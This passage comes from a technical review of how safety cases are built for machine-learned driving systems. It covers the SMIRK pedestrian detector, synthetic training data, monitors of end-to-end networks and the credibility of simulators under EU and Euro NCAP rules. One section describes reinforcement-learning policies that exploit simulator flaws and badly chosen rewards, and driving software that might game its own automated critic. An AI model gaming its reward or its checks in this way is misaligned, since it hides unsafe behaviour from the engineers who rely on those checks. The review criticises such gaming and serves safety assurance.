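The team also claims that the data is balanced. Across the three datasets combined, half of the simulated people are men, 37.5 per cent are women and 12.5 per cent are children, which is fairly close to the shares among pedestrians killed in Sweden (57, 31 and 12 per cent). But the detector was trained on two men, one woman and no children.

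### What the tests found

On the verification images, the detector easily met its targets for finding pedestrians. Within 50 metres, it missed them in 0.18 per cent of images. But it produced 2.1 false detections per 1,000 images, about twice the limit, and in roughly half of these it mistook a pyramid for a pedestrian.

The anomaly check fixed this using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. SMIRK skips the check within 10 metres, where it was unreliable. With the check on, false detections fell to 0.15 per 1,000 images, and none were shapes. Most were distant children whom the detector had found but outlined badly.

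The check also rejected many pedestrians, as the results for particular groups of verification images show. The groups overlap.

| Group | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly check | Share found with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 metres | 165 | 2,927 | 96.6% |
| 50 to 80 metres | 45 | 45 | 99.9% |
| Walking | 3,538 | 5,134 | 96.5% |
| Running | 716 | 1,882 | 96.7% |
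| Partly outside the picture | 165 | 226 | 78.1% |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 99.9% |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 96.2% |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 93.6% |

Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range that SMIRK has to cover. The researchers use "occluded" to describe pedestrians partly outside the picture. Nobody in these scenes is hidden behind a parked car, because the ODD has no parked cars.

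The construction worker is a bigger problem. Of the 2,762 misses the anomaly check added, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were images of him. The three people in the verification data moved through the same scenes, so each should appear in about 29,000 images at that range. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9 per cent of his close-range images, above the 7 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues apply the limit to all pedestrians together and conclude that SMIRK meets it. But they also require SMIRK to recognize pedestrians whatever they look like, and a driver might well meet a construction worker on a country road.

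SMIRK also failed the team's written target for sequences of five images, which allows it to miss the pedestrian at least twice in no more than 1 per cent of sequences. It did so in 2.3 per cent of sequences with the anomaly check on and 0.13 per cent without it. The researchers recorded the 2.3 per cent result as a pass because they tested against a limit of 3 per cent.

For the deployment stage, the team tested the complete system in the simulator. Covering every combination of the chosen distances, speeds, angles and people would have taken 2,430 scenes. They ran 25, selected so that every pair of settings appeared at least once, and another 13 with shapes. They then repeated the tests with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 original pedestrian scenes and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20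 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car hardly slowed before hitting them.

Four of the 25 scenes featured the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. The system tests therefore did not show the problem found in the image tests, probably because there were too few system tests.

When the anomaly check rejects a pedestrian, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. The researchers consider this acceptable for driver assistance. An automated driving system (ADS) would need another safe response to unfamiliar images.

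### Everything that isn't a pedestrian

Borg and colleagues' most important lesson is about negative examples, the parts of an image that are not pedestrians. A detector learns from these what to ignore. Recordings of real roads are full of them, including bins, signs, statues and bushes. But SMIRK's images contain only what someone scripted, and almost nothing varies except the people, shapes and clouds.

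SMIRK's detector therefore learned to tell people from tarmac, grass, sky and cylinders. Cylinders appeared in only 0.23 per cent of the development images, but the team found that without them the detector couldn't reliably distinguish people from simple shapes. A developer can list the kinds of pedestrian that a dataset should include, but there is no obvious limit to the things that aren't pedestrians. Borg and colleagues say it is still an open question how to write data requirements for synthetic negative examples.

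Later research suggests that they were right to worry. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, trained detectors for roadside lidar entirely on synthetic scans of real intersections. When they tried the detectors on real scans from Los Angeles, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were objects missing from the simulation, such as bollards, bins, sign posts and shrubs. The researchers added eight kinds of simulated clutter to the training data. They also made the system give less weight to "pedestrians" that appeared in the same place in most scans, but this only works for a sensor that doesn't move.

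Synthetic training can also make a detector miss real people. In *UnrealEvent* (2026), a detector trained on a single simulated pedestrian model missed about 90 per cent of real pedestrians. It used an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of ordinary images. The use of a single pedestrian model was only part of the problem, because the detector also missed 87 per cent of real vehicles.

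A few hundred real images can help a lot. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) tested a newer YOLO network on real roadside images, scoring how well its boxes overlapped the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The network scored 0.80 with its original training on ordinary photographs, 0.54 after training on images from the simulator CARLA, and 0.89 after 500 real roadside images were added to the CARLA images. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) found that 400 real lidar frames almost closed the gap between a detector trained on synthetic data and one trained on real data.

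Work on SMIRK itself has mostly added pedestrians to its scenes. In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) considered the original scenes unrepresentative of city crossings because they never show more than one pedestrian. They created 104 new crossing patterns, with up to three people coming from each side, and used them to classify crossings in real video. They did not use the patterns to retrain SMIRK's detector or extend its safety case, and the patterns don't include the missing bins and bushes.

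### Taking the case onto a real road

The safety case for even this tiny ODD takes up most of a 74-page paper. The two hazards would be the same for a real car. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over too, and the data and deployment stages to change the most.

The claim that the data is complete holds only in the simulator. The team chose its pedestrians from Pro-SiVIC's catalogue, and the ODD contains only people from that catalogue, so the data covers everyone in the ODD. For a real road, the developer would have to find out who walks there, including people pushing prams or carrying umbrellas, and record enough of them to test the detector.

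AMLAS also requires evidence that the test platform is similar to the one on which the system will run. For SMIRK, both platforms are Pro-SiVIC. Its simulated radar is especially simple, since every person reflects the signal in the same way and every shape reflects it like a sphere. The researchers acknowledge that more realistic radar might have changed the results. A developer could measure the reflections from real people and objects on a test track, then repeat some of the simulated braking tests there.

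The developer would also need evidence that the detector treats simulated and real images alike. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) shows one way to check this, by comparing a detector's performance on artificially darkened images of well-lit people with its performance on real images of people in low light. When the camera's noise was simulated carefully, the results were statistically indistinguishable on several measures, but not on one that required very accurate bounding boxes.

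A network can give similar outputs for a real image and its simulated copy while relying on different parts of each, such as the road markings in the real image and an oddity in the sky in the copy. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared real images with copies from ten image generators, using three driving networks. They identified the parts a network relied on by looking for small changes to an image that would alter the network's output. The similarity of a network's outputs for the two images was a poor indicator of whether it relied on the same parts of them.

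### Repairing the claim about ghost braking

The claim that SMIRK doesn't brake for ghosts needs the most work. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording a defeater, including the claim it affects, why it matters, how to deal with it and what risk remains. For a hypothetical version of SMIRK in a real car, the main entries might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Original claim | SMIRK does not brake for objects that aren't pedestrians. |
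| Original evidence | It did not brake for any of the shapes in the simulated system tests. |
| Defeater | The tests contained only simple shapes on an empty road. Real roads have bins, signs and bushes, and other detectors trained on synthetic data have mistaken these for people. |
| Repaired claim | On country roads in clear daylight, ghost braking is rarer than an agreed rate per 1,000 km, and SMIRK meets its limit for missed pedestrians in every group, including road workers. |
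| New training data | Real images of country roads without people, and simulated scenes with roadside clutter. |
| New evidence | Drives on roads that were not used for training, with SMIRK running but disconnected from the brakes; track tests with real objects and with dummies in different clothes. |
| Remaining risk | SMIRK may still brake for objects too rare to appear in the drives. The developer investigates every ghost braking after release. |

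The repaired claim uses a rate per 1,000 km because the original limit of one false detection per 1,000 images says little about how often the car would brake. An object that the car would hit in four seconds can appear in up to 40 images, at ten images a second. If SMIRK only just met the limit, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false detection would be

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04,

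or about 4 per cent per object. Suppose that the radar reports 50 harmless objects per 1,000 km and that one false detection is enough to make the car brake. There would then be about two ghost brakings per 1,000 km. SMIRK did much better than its limit in the simulator, but only real driving can show how many harmless objects the radar would report and how often the detector would mistake them for people.

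The repaired claim covers missed pedestrians too, because a stricter anomaly check would reject more bins but probably also more construction workers. The developer therefore has to measure both kinds of error with the same settings. Simulated images are still useful for finding out why the check rejects someone. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call synthetic data used this way a "probe". For example, the developer could dress the businesswoman in the construction worker's clothes, change nothing else, and see whether SMIRK stops recognizing her.

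## How is the case made when one network does all the driving?

SMIRK's safety case starts from the requirement that its detector find at least 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. An end-to-end system may have no separate detector to which such a requirement could apply. If the car brakes too late for a pedestrian, the developer can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect her, predicted she would stop, or planned badly.

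Many end-to-end systems produce intermediate output that developers can test, such as a list of nearby objects. But a correct list doesn't show that the planned path takes those objects into account. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, describe how this conflicts with the standards. ISO 26262 sets requirements for components whose failure modes engineers can list, but the end-to-end systems that drive best are the ones whose failure modes are hardest to list.

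A safety case still has to break its main claim into smaller ones. Because the network can't be divided into separate parts, researchers have instead split up the work of building it, the situations it drives in or the range of images it might receive. Others have added a second, simpler system alongside it.

### Dividing up the work

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) divide up the development process. Most of them work at the University of Warwick, and one is a safety engineer at Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end driving systems. They use Assurance 2.0, which builds on the five-step form of claims-argument-evidence and requires writers to either answer each defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) or openly accept the remaining risk.

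Their argument replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. A side claim is that the requirements are complete and correct. The argument then covers 15 steps across three phases: setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. For each step, the developer has to justify the people, tools, methods, materials (such as datasets and test results) and surrounding organisation, and show how someone checked each of the five. That makes at least 15 × 5 × 2 = 150 small arguments, which the researchers keep in spreadsheets.

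The scheme was applied to AV2.0, Wayve's single-network driving system. In the test-planning step, for example, the manager's CV and a check of their qualifications support the claim that the test manager is suitable. For training data, the evidence includes a report from OASISS, a method for scoring datasets against the operational design domain (ODD). A simulator would presumably count as a tool and its output as material, so the developer would have to justify both.

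This makes it hard to overlook things such as who checks the data. But having a well-qualified test manager does not show that the car stops at red lights. Evidence of how the car drives would mostly belong under the materials of the testing phase, which the published case study does not cover. It covers only the requirements documents, the testers and the monitoring methods, and it names the kinds of evidence Wayve would need but gives no test results. The scheme also includes building the system in the requirements phase instead of giving it a separate one. That is an odd place for training, which determines nearly everything an end-to-end system does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their ways of measuring evidence are qualitative and not yet good enough for complex evidence.

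### Dividing up the driving

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety argument by what the car is doing and what its passenger has asked for. A vision-language-action (VLA) system takes instructions in ordinary language along with its camera images, and can describe its driving in words. Taking instructions creates a new hazard, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when a child is standing behind it.

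The RAISE method starts with a hazard analysis of nine situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. The developer then uses one argument template to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions in these situations, and another to argue that it accepts safe ones. Both are needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim but never reach its destination.

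Anyone can observe this behaviour from outside, so a developer can test it without knowing how the network reaches its decisions. But the situations are very broad. "At an intersection" includes both a quiet village junction and a six-lane crossing in heavy rain, and an instruction to turn left may be safe at one and dangerous at the other. The developer has to keep dividing the situations into narrower ones, or argue that the tests sample each of them well.

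The researchers built a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that drives using only a camera. Its main claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated context for that claim is that the system runs in the CARLA simulator. As with SMIRK, the argument therefore doesn't have to address the sim-to-real gap. To reuse it for a real car, a developer would have to remove that context and provide new evidence for every claim about driving.

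According to another line, vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Real people don't. They wave cars through, or hurry across when they think a driver will stop. One of the researchers' reasons for accepting safe instructions also comes from the simulator, where SimLingo has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points.

### Covering the gaps between tests

Tests leave gaps, however finely a developer divides up the driving conditions. A car that copes with clear weather and thick fog might fail in light fog. Ghalan and colleagues tried to cover such gaps with formal verification, which calculates limits on a network's output for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tested.

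They trained four small steering networks in CARLA, two for a highway and two for an urban main road. On each road, one network learned in clear conditions only, and the other also learned in fog, at night and with a low sun. At points along each road, the researchers rendered the same view in clear conditions and in fog, then defined every mixture of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

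Here x is the image as an array of pixel values and s is the strength of the fog. They did the same for night and low sun. A simulator suits this well because it can change only the weather, which isn't possible on a real drive.

An algorithm called CROWN then takes a range of values of s and works through the network layer by layer, calculating upper and lower limits at each one. The final range must contain every steering command the network could give for those values, though it may be wider than necessary. The researchers split s into 16 intervals because smaller intervals give tighter limits.

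They also had to decide how much steering error is too much. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. A small, constant steering error Δδ moves the car sideways by about

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

after T seconds, where v is its speed and L is the distance between its front and rear axles. At 8.94 metres per second (20 mph), with L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees takes the car to the edge of its lane. A network passes if fog can't change its average steering along the road by more than this, even if the fog has a different strength at every point. The researchers chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars began to leave the highway lane, then used the same value on the main road.

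On the highway, the calculations agreed with the test laps in every case. On the main road, the network trained in all four conditions failed the calculations for fog and for night, although it had stayed in its lane in both on the test laps. The calculations allow for fog that varies from point to point in the worst possible pattern, which is unlikely in real fog, so these results are cautious rather than wrong.

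Strangely, the network trained only in clear conditions had a larger average steering error on the main road at some partial strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. In fog, the error was 69 per cent of the limit at full strength but 101 per cent at a strength of 0.41. With a low sun, it was 37 per cent at full strength and 187 per cent at 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases. But the car left its lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated error was within the limit. The calculation therefore seems to have missed failures in the conditions the researchers tested by driving, perhaps because averaging over a whole lap hides a problem at one bend.

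The researchers have not yet tested the network's driving at intermediate fog strengths. An even mixture of a clear image and a foggy one may also differ from light fog. They had already abandoned a mathematical model of fog because their network reacted to it much more strongly than to CARLA's fog, and the mixtures could have a similar problem.

The method also measures only the errors a condition adds to those a network already makes in clear weather. One network passed for low sun on the main road even though its car had used the full 0.668 metres in its test laps.

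Each calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as running one driving test, and covers every strength of fog. But larger networks need more computation. The largest of the four had about 100,000 artificial neurons, used one camera and only steered, at a constant 20 mph. The researchers had to leave out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element. For now, the method is better suited to a small network with one job, such as a backup lane-keeper, than to a network that does all the driving.

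### Checking every path

A developer can also treat the network as a black box and have a simpler system, called a monitor, check each path it proposes before the car follows it. The safety case then depends partly on the monitor, which engineers can analyse. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 kilometres and the monitor catches 94 per cent of them. The car would then follow a dangerous path about once every 170,000 kilometres, provided the monitor does as well on the road as it did in tests.

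*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind. The monitor uses camera images to build an overhead map of the surroundings and predict where everyone will be over the next three seconds. It checks whether the planned path would cause a collision or run a stop sign or red light, and whether the car is stuck. If enough recent checks find a hazard, a rule-based driver takes over. This driver plans a path around obstacles and sets its speed by the distance to whatever is ahead. The network regains control after 20 checks in a row find no hazard.

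The researchers added Argus to three end-to-end systems and tested them on 220 short routes in CARLA. They also ran a version in which the simulator gave Argus the exact positions of everything around the car.

| System | Routes completed without a violation: alone | With Argus | With Argus and exact positions | Collisions per km: alone | With Argus | With Argus and exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
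| TCP | 15% | 33% | 39% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14% | 40% | 52% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17% | 39% | 45% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus clearly helps, though the researchers' main figure, an average rise of 150 per cent in the systems' driving scores, makes the improvement look larger than it is. That average combines a rise of 54 per cent on the short routes with one of 247 per cent on 20 long routes, where scores rose from below 1 out of 100 to around 2. No system completed a long route without a violation, with or without Argus.

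Argus anticipated about 94 per cent of violations, but roughly a third of its takeovers were unnecessary. On a real road, such a takeover could cause ghost braking.

The researchers also give a proof that Argus keeps the car safe if its perception and its model of how vehicles move are accurate. Yet the cars had about four collisions per kilometre even when Argus was given the exact position of everything, so some of the proof's other assumptions must fail often. For example, the collision guarantee covers only hitting something ahead, and Argus predicts that pedestrians will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The rule-based driver's settings also include braking at 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road.

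A monitor is most useful when it fails in different situations from the network. Argus and the network both rely on cameras, so they may share blind spots, just as networks trained in the same simulator can. A monitor with its own lidar or radar, tested on real recordings, would strengthen the safety case.

### When the policy learned by practice

Reinforcement learning needs extra care because the policy tends to learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if that behaviour exploits a flaw in the simulator. The Tartu cars did this with the missing tyre friction and the badly chosen red-light penalty.

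*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the six stages of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) to policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the adapted version, AMLAS-RL, the developer replaces the datasets that AMLAS calls for with a training plan and an internal test plan. A separate team writes a verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they can't tune the policy to pass.

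The properties AMLAS requires of data now apply to the simulator. The simulator must reproduce real physics, cover the operating environment and give the policy the same kind of sensor input as the real vehicle. The developers must also record the reward function, and the verification team must measure safety directly, because a policy that exploits the reward will still score well on it. The team examines whole sequences of actions, since a single turn of the wheel may look harmless even when it is part of an unsafe sequence.

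The AMLAS-RL paper demonstrates its method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in "unsafe zones" that could damage its cargo.

| Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
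| Hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed its developers' tests but failed when the verification team started it close to the obstacle, which is a good reason to have a separate team. But the developers' pass was already weak, because a result of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials is too close to the limit to show that the true rate is above 60 per cent. The researchers also checked the unsafe-zone requirement only on average, although it applies to any mission, so many individual missions may have broken it.

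The example also avoids the hardest part of using a simulator, which is showing that the results carry over to the real world. Imrie and colleagues say that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which is easy because the vehicle exists only in simulation. They leave evidence about the move to reality for later work with a physical robot. The developer of a self-driving car would need that evidence now. The developer could start by running the policy in a second simulator built by another team, where any trick that exploits a flaw in the first will probably stop working.

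Waymo says that without a good automated critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But by Waymo's account, the critic helps both to train the software and to check improvements before release. If the software learned to exploit a blind spot in the critic during training, the critic would probably miss the problem again in the check. Waymo also has crash data and human reviewers, which could reveal what the critic missed.

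### What the companies have published

Waymo has published the most about how its system works. It trains its model end to end, but the model also outputs objects and road features in a form that other software can check. The validation layer that checks each planned path is itself partly AI, according to Waymo, so it needs its own safety argument. Waymo calls this layer independent, but also says that the model that plans the path produces signals for validating it. If the layer relies on that model to detect pedestrians, it can't catch a path that endangers someone the model has missed. Waymo doesn't explain in these accounts how much information the model and the layer share.

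According to Waymo (2025), a steering committee and a safety board decide whether the software is ready for a new city. They check that the remaining risk stays within targets set in advance. An outsider would also need the targets and the results to judge their decision.

NVIDIA sells driving technology to other companies, and its design resembles Argus. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows an end-to-end model running beside a modular system, with safety checks that pass on either the model's plan or a fallback. The company also offers tools and guidelines for building a safety case for anything from driver assistance to robotaxis. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes simulated tests and a laboratory that inspects how partners have fitted NVIDIA's safety technology, but it contains no safety case or test results. The carmaker or robotaxi company would have to supply those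 for its own vehicle.

The Warwick case study shows what a safety argument for Wayve could look like. The journalist Norihiko Shirouzu reports that Wayve's network also produces a "safety map" of safe paths through the traffic. Engineers could inspect this map, but they would still need evidence that it is correct and that the car follows it.

### Are modular systems easier to assure?

Modular systems make it easier to find and fix faults. Shirouzu notes that engineers could more easily work out why earlier, rule-coded cars chose a particular path. If a detector misses people in dark coats, its developer can improve the detector and measure the difference. Separate parts also make rare failures easier to study, as in BMW's calculation for three sensors.

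Defenders of end-to-end systems can reply that safety depends on how the whole car drives. In a modular design, a detector can meet its target while the planner misuses its output, a weakness that Guan and colleagues point to. Wang and colleagues also tested Apollo, a modular system, on the same short routes as the three end-to-end systems. On its own, Apollo completed 13 per cent of the routes without a violation, slightly fewer than any of the other three. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the end-to-end systems had trained on the benchmark's own data, but it shows that a car with separate, inspectable parts can still drive badly.

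Modular and end-to-end driving systems both need tests of the whole car, and those tests matter most in deciding whether it is safe enough. With a modular system, evidence about the parts can fill in where whole-car tests are scarce, especially for rare events. The developer of an end-to-end system loses much of that evidence and has to replace it with a good monitor or many more whole-car tests. For rare events, most of those tests will be simulated, so the safety case depends even more on the simulator's accuracy.

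## When can a simulator's results be believed?

A simulator can be accurate about some things but not others. A simple model of a car's brakes may predict stopping distances well, but it can't show whether the car would notice a pedestrian. Developers therefore need a credibility assessment before they use simulated tests in a safety case. This is a check that the simulation toolchain, the set of tools that together produce the test evidence, is good enough for the specific way they use its results.

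*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart in a simulator and on rollers in a laboratory. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory. The cart often failed to recognise a car ahead, it couldn't speed up again after a braking command until it had stopped completely, and its lidar missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot. The simulator tests had concentrated on the control software, but these problems came from off-the-shelf equipment that didn't behave as the engineers had assumed. The simulator also ran slower than real time, and its timing varied so much that the engineers couldn't repeat a test exactly.

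The laboratory tests were also misleading. The "car ahead" was a picture printed on a white panel, and the cart's detector often mistook the panel for a bed. *Using simulation*, guidance by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai drawn from the same project, advises developers to establish how far they can trust both passes and failures, since errors in the simulator may cause either.

### The assessment in EU law

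EU law sets out a credibility assessment in Annex III, Part 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of automated driving systems (ADS) in fully automated vehicles. Part 4 lists five properties that make a simulation credible:

- capability: what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces the data it is supposed to match
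- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: how much training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the operational design domain (ODD) and the system under test

To show that its toolchain has these properties, a manufacturer has to document how it built, checked and used the toolchain. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to use simulated tests as evidence that its car brakes for pedestrians at night.

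The assessment starts with management. The company must store every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for the approval, and be able to trace each result to a version and its settings. It must also show that the people who validate the toolchain and the people who run the tests are competent. If it bought part of the toolchain, such as a world model, it has to explain why it trusts that part.

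Next, in the analysis and description, the company explains what the tests are for, what the toolchain assumes (for example, how coats reflect headlights) and why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for that purpose. It also rates how critical each tool is, based on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Less critical tools may not need a full assessment.

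For the data pedigree, the company records which real data it used to check the toolchain and shows that the data covers the functions it wants to simulate. Daytime recordings wouldn't be enough for simulating night driving. If the simulation has random elements, the company must measure how much the results vary and be able to rerun any test exactly. A generative model usually starts from random noise, so the company would have to save that noise or the number used to generate it.

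Verification checks that the toolchain does what its designers intended. Engineers look for bugs, estimate rounding errors and carry out a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly to see which ones affect the results most. If slightly less tyre grip turns many safe stops into collisions, the company needs to measure tyre grip carefully.

The company validates the toolchain by comparing it with the real world. It can validate the sensor models, the vehicle model and the complete simulation separately. It then estimates the uncertainty in the toolchain's inputs, settings and model structure, and works out how uncertain this makes the results. If simulated stopping distances could be wrong by 2 metres, the company might count a test as a pass only when the simulated car stops more than 2 metres short of a pedestrian.

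The company puts all this in a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority reviews. The authority may also run its own physical tests. This process sets the conditions under which the toolchain may support the safety assessment, such as adult pedestrians on dry roads at up to 50 km/h. Even under those conditions, an authority may not approve a vehicle on simulation alone.

Part 4 contains no numerical thresholds. The manufacturer chooses what to compare and how close the match must be, then justifies its choices. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), from the Commission's research centre, gives guidance that manufacturers don't have to follow. It includes two ways of expressing how credible a toolchain is.

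The text is also dated. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, but Part 4 of the consolidated version of 24 March is the same as in 2022. Part 4 doesn't mention generative models, and some of its checks suit them poorly. For example, it suggests comparing a simulation's calculations with exact solutions where they exist. Engineers can do this for a braking car, but there is no exact solution for what a flooded street looks like. Checking a world model's code shows only that the software runs as intended, because what the model has learned about water is in its weights.

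### The first international scheme

In October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, which sets out how to qualify a "virtual test environment" for automated driving (ISO, 2026). According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it is the first international standard of its kind and covers qualification at three levels: the environment's performance, the process of developing it, and how people use it. A simulator that closely matches reality could still produce unreliable results if a careless update breaks it or a tester uses it for roads it can't represent.

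The scheme covers open-loop and closed-loop testing, and manufacturers can use it to support their evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185. But it doesn't cover validating individual models, such as a lidar model or a model of how the car moves. It also doesn't cover how well the driving system performs, so a car that gets a perfect score in a qualified environment may still be unsafe.

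World models make it harder to distinguish an individual model from the whole environment, since one network may produce the street, the weather and the sensor data together. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which contributed to the standard, told Highways News that the company hopes the standard will develop to cover "the latest advances in simulation methods", which suggests that it doesn't yet cover them fully.

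### The same scenario, twice

The most direct way to validate a toolchain is to run the same scenario on a track and in simulation, then compare the results. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, gives numerical limits for this comparison in *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). From 2026, it lets manufacturers use simulation to predict how their driver-assistance systems will perform. After receiving the predictions, it picks some at random and tests them on a track, so manufacturers can't adjust their simulators to suit the chosen tests.

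For a pedestrian crossing the road, the main limits are:

- The time to collision when the car starts braking must match to within 0.25 seconds. This is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian if it didn't slow down.
- The impact speed must match to within 1 metre per second.
- The car's acceleration over time must score at least 0.5 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

At least 75 per cent of the track checks in each group of scenarios must meet the criteria. Euro NCAP marked most of these values as provisional.

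Suppose a manufacturer's simulated car always brakes when the time to collision is 0.9 seconds, but the real car brakes at 0.7 seconds. Both then slow down at 8 m/s². If v is the car's speed, t the time to collision when it brakes and a its deceleration, it hits the pedestrian at a speed of

√(v² − 2avt),

or stops in time if the number under the root is zero or less. Four checks would give these results:

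| Speed | Simulated car | Real car | Difference in impact speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Stops 3.1 m short | Stops 2.0 m short | 0 | Pass |
| 30 km/h | Stops 3.2 m short | Stops 1.5 m short | 0 | Pass |
| 40 km/h | Stops 2.3 m short | Stops 0.1 m short | 0 | Pass |
| 50 km/h | Stops 0.4 m short | Hits the pedestrian at 22 km/h | 6.1 m/s | Fail |

The simulator passes three of the four checks, or 75 per cent, which makes it acceptable under these criteria even though it predicted a safe stop in a test where the real car hit the pedestrian.

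The other two measures don't reveal the problem. The braking times differ by 0.2 seconds, which is within the limit. The acceleration curves match perfectly, because Euro NCAP lines up the start of braking before comparing them. The distance left at the end differs by more than a metre in all three checks that passed, so comparing it would have helped. Euro NCAP sets a limit of 1 metre for this distance when the obstacle is straight ahead, but doesn't use the measure for crossings.

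The real car brakes late in every check, which suggests a common cause. Its camera may need a moment to recognise the pedestrian. Euro NCAP allows manufacturers to assume "perfect perception", in which the simulated sensors detect everything in their field of view, and this could hide such a delay. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer with these results could limit the envelope to 30 km/h, or add the delay to its simulator and revalidate the simulator with new track tests. A few wrong predictions may be tolerable in a safety rating, but the developer of a car with nobody supervising it needs to explain each one.

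### How closely have simulators matched real driving?

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, reported one of the best-known results. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, says that the company's simulator, Waabi World, is 99.7 per cent realistic. Urtasun, who founded Waabi, calls the method "pair-setting". Engineers rebuild a recorded drive in the simulator, including the other vehicles, the weather and the light. They then let the same driving software drive the simulated truck from the same starting point, while the simulated traffic reacts to it. The realism score is

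(1 − average relative distance) × 100,

where the distance is between the simulated truck's path and the real one's.

Urtasun has a good argument for comparing individual drives. A simulated truck and a real one might brake hard equally often but for different reasons. The simulated truck might detect nonexistent pedestrians in crowds, while the real one mistakes pieces of tyre for obstacles. Their overall statistics would match, but the simulator would reveal nothing about the real truck's problem.

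The average score can hide a similar failure. If 99 drives score 99.9 and one scores 80, the average is still 99.7. That drive might be the only one in which the real truck had to brake hard. The five examples in Urtasun's article, which score between 99.0 and 99.8, all show routine manoeuvres such as changing lanes and taking an exit.

The error also depends on the distance travelled. In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun said that over 30 metres, the simulator predicts positions to within 10 centimetres. The company restarts the simulation from a new recording about every 20 seconds, and a truck at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres in that time. If the error stayed at 0.3 per cent of the distance, it would reach 1.8 metres. An error of that size forwards or backwards matters little, but sideways it would put the truck over the lane line. Jamie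 Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, said the match was strong but its significance was unclear without technical details. Urtasun's article doesn't give the number of drives or the worst scores, so calling the result "irrefutable evidence" goes too far.

Other researchers have tested whether a simulator ranks driving policies correctly, which is easier than predicting each drive. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions of a policy in a world model and in real vehicles. The two rankings agreed for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The minus signs presumably mean that one test counted good driving and the other bad. With only six versions, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.98 for the size of the weaker correlation. A simulator can also rank the versions correctly while underestimating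 how often all of them brake late.

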